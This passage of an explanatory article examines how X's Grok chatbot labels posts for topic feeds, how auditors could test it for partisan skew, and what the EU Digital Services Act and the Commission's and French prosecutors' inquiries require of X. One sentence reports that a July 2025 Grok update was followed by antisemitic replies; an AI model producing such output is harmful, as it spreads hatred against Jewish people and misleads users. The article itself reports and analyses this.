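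A chatbot that gives balanced answers could still produce skewed labels. If one political side uses more slang, irony or memes, Grok might miss more of its posts even if it favours neither side. Vague instructions could also skew the labels. For example, a post about crimes committed by immigrants could go under immigration, crime or both, and the choice affects which arguments people see in each feed.

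In their experiments on X, Piccardi and colleagues report that their language model recognised hostile attitudes about as reliably as trained people agreed with one another. This offers some reassurance about accuracy in general, but their model wasn't X's, and good average accuracy can hide a difference between the two parties. To check Grok, auditors could have people from both parties label a balanced set of posts, then compare how often Grok missed posts from each side. They would need to repeat the check after updates, since an update to the chatbot in July 2025 was followed by antisemitic replies.

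### What EU law requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires X to explain in its terms and conditions, in plain language, the main criteria its recommendation systems use and why some count for more than others. X must also describe any options users have for changing those criteria. The weights X published in August give more detail than this requires, but they were published as code rather than in plain language. For Custom Timelines, a full explanation would presumably include how Grok decides what a post is about.

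Article 38 also requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer for each recommendation system at least one option that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. One example of such an option is a list of posts from followed accounts, newest first.

It is less clear how this applies to topic feeds. They use each person's interests, which sounds like profiling. If they count as a separate recommendation system, X would have to offer European users a version without profiling, such as all robotics posts in chronological order. If they count as part of the same system as For You, a chronological Following feed might be enough.

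Very large platforms must also identify and reduce serious risks in their services, including risks to elections and public debate. They must do this before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Auto-translate might be such a feature, since it changed which posts hundreds of millions of people could read.

### The Commission's inquiry in December 2026

The European Commission has been investigating X since December 2023. In January 2026, on the day it opened its case over Grok's images, it extended that investigation to all the serious risks of X's recommendation systems, including the switch to a Grok-based ranker. It has not announced a decision on these systems. The €120 million fine it imposed in December 2025 concerned blue checkmarks, X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

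TikTok is further along in the process than X. On 6 November the Commission accused it of letting its For You feed draw users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major network's engagement-based recommendations. The Commission had therefore made no such accusation against X by then. The accusation against TikTok is preliminary, and the company can still respond. If it stands, it could cost TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

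X has reason to worry about the TikTok case, because X also ranks posts by predicted reactions. But the Commission's objection in that case is to repeated exposure to distressing videos, and it would need other evidence to show that X's feed distorts political debate. The Nature experiment is some of the best evidence available, though its participants were American and used X's old ranker.

Vergnolle argued on 3 December that the outcome of the case over Grok's images could affect the law's future, and that a weak result would also cast doubt on the law's use against disinformation and addictive design. Vergnolle added that the American government is putting intense pressure on European regulators to enforce the law less strictly.

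LexisNexis' *Elon Musk’s X to open source new algorithm in seven days* reports that French prosecutors have been looking into suspected bias in X's algorithm since July 2025, in what X calls a "politically-motivated criminal investigation". It also reports that the Commission had ordered X to keep records relating to its algorithms and to illegal content until the end of 2026. That order will expire within weeks unless the Commission extends it again.
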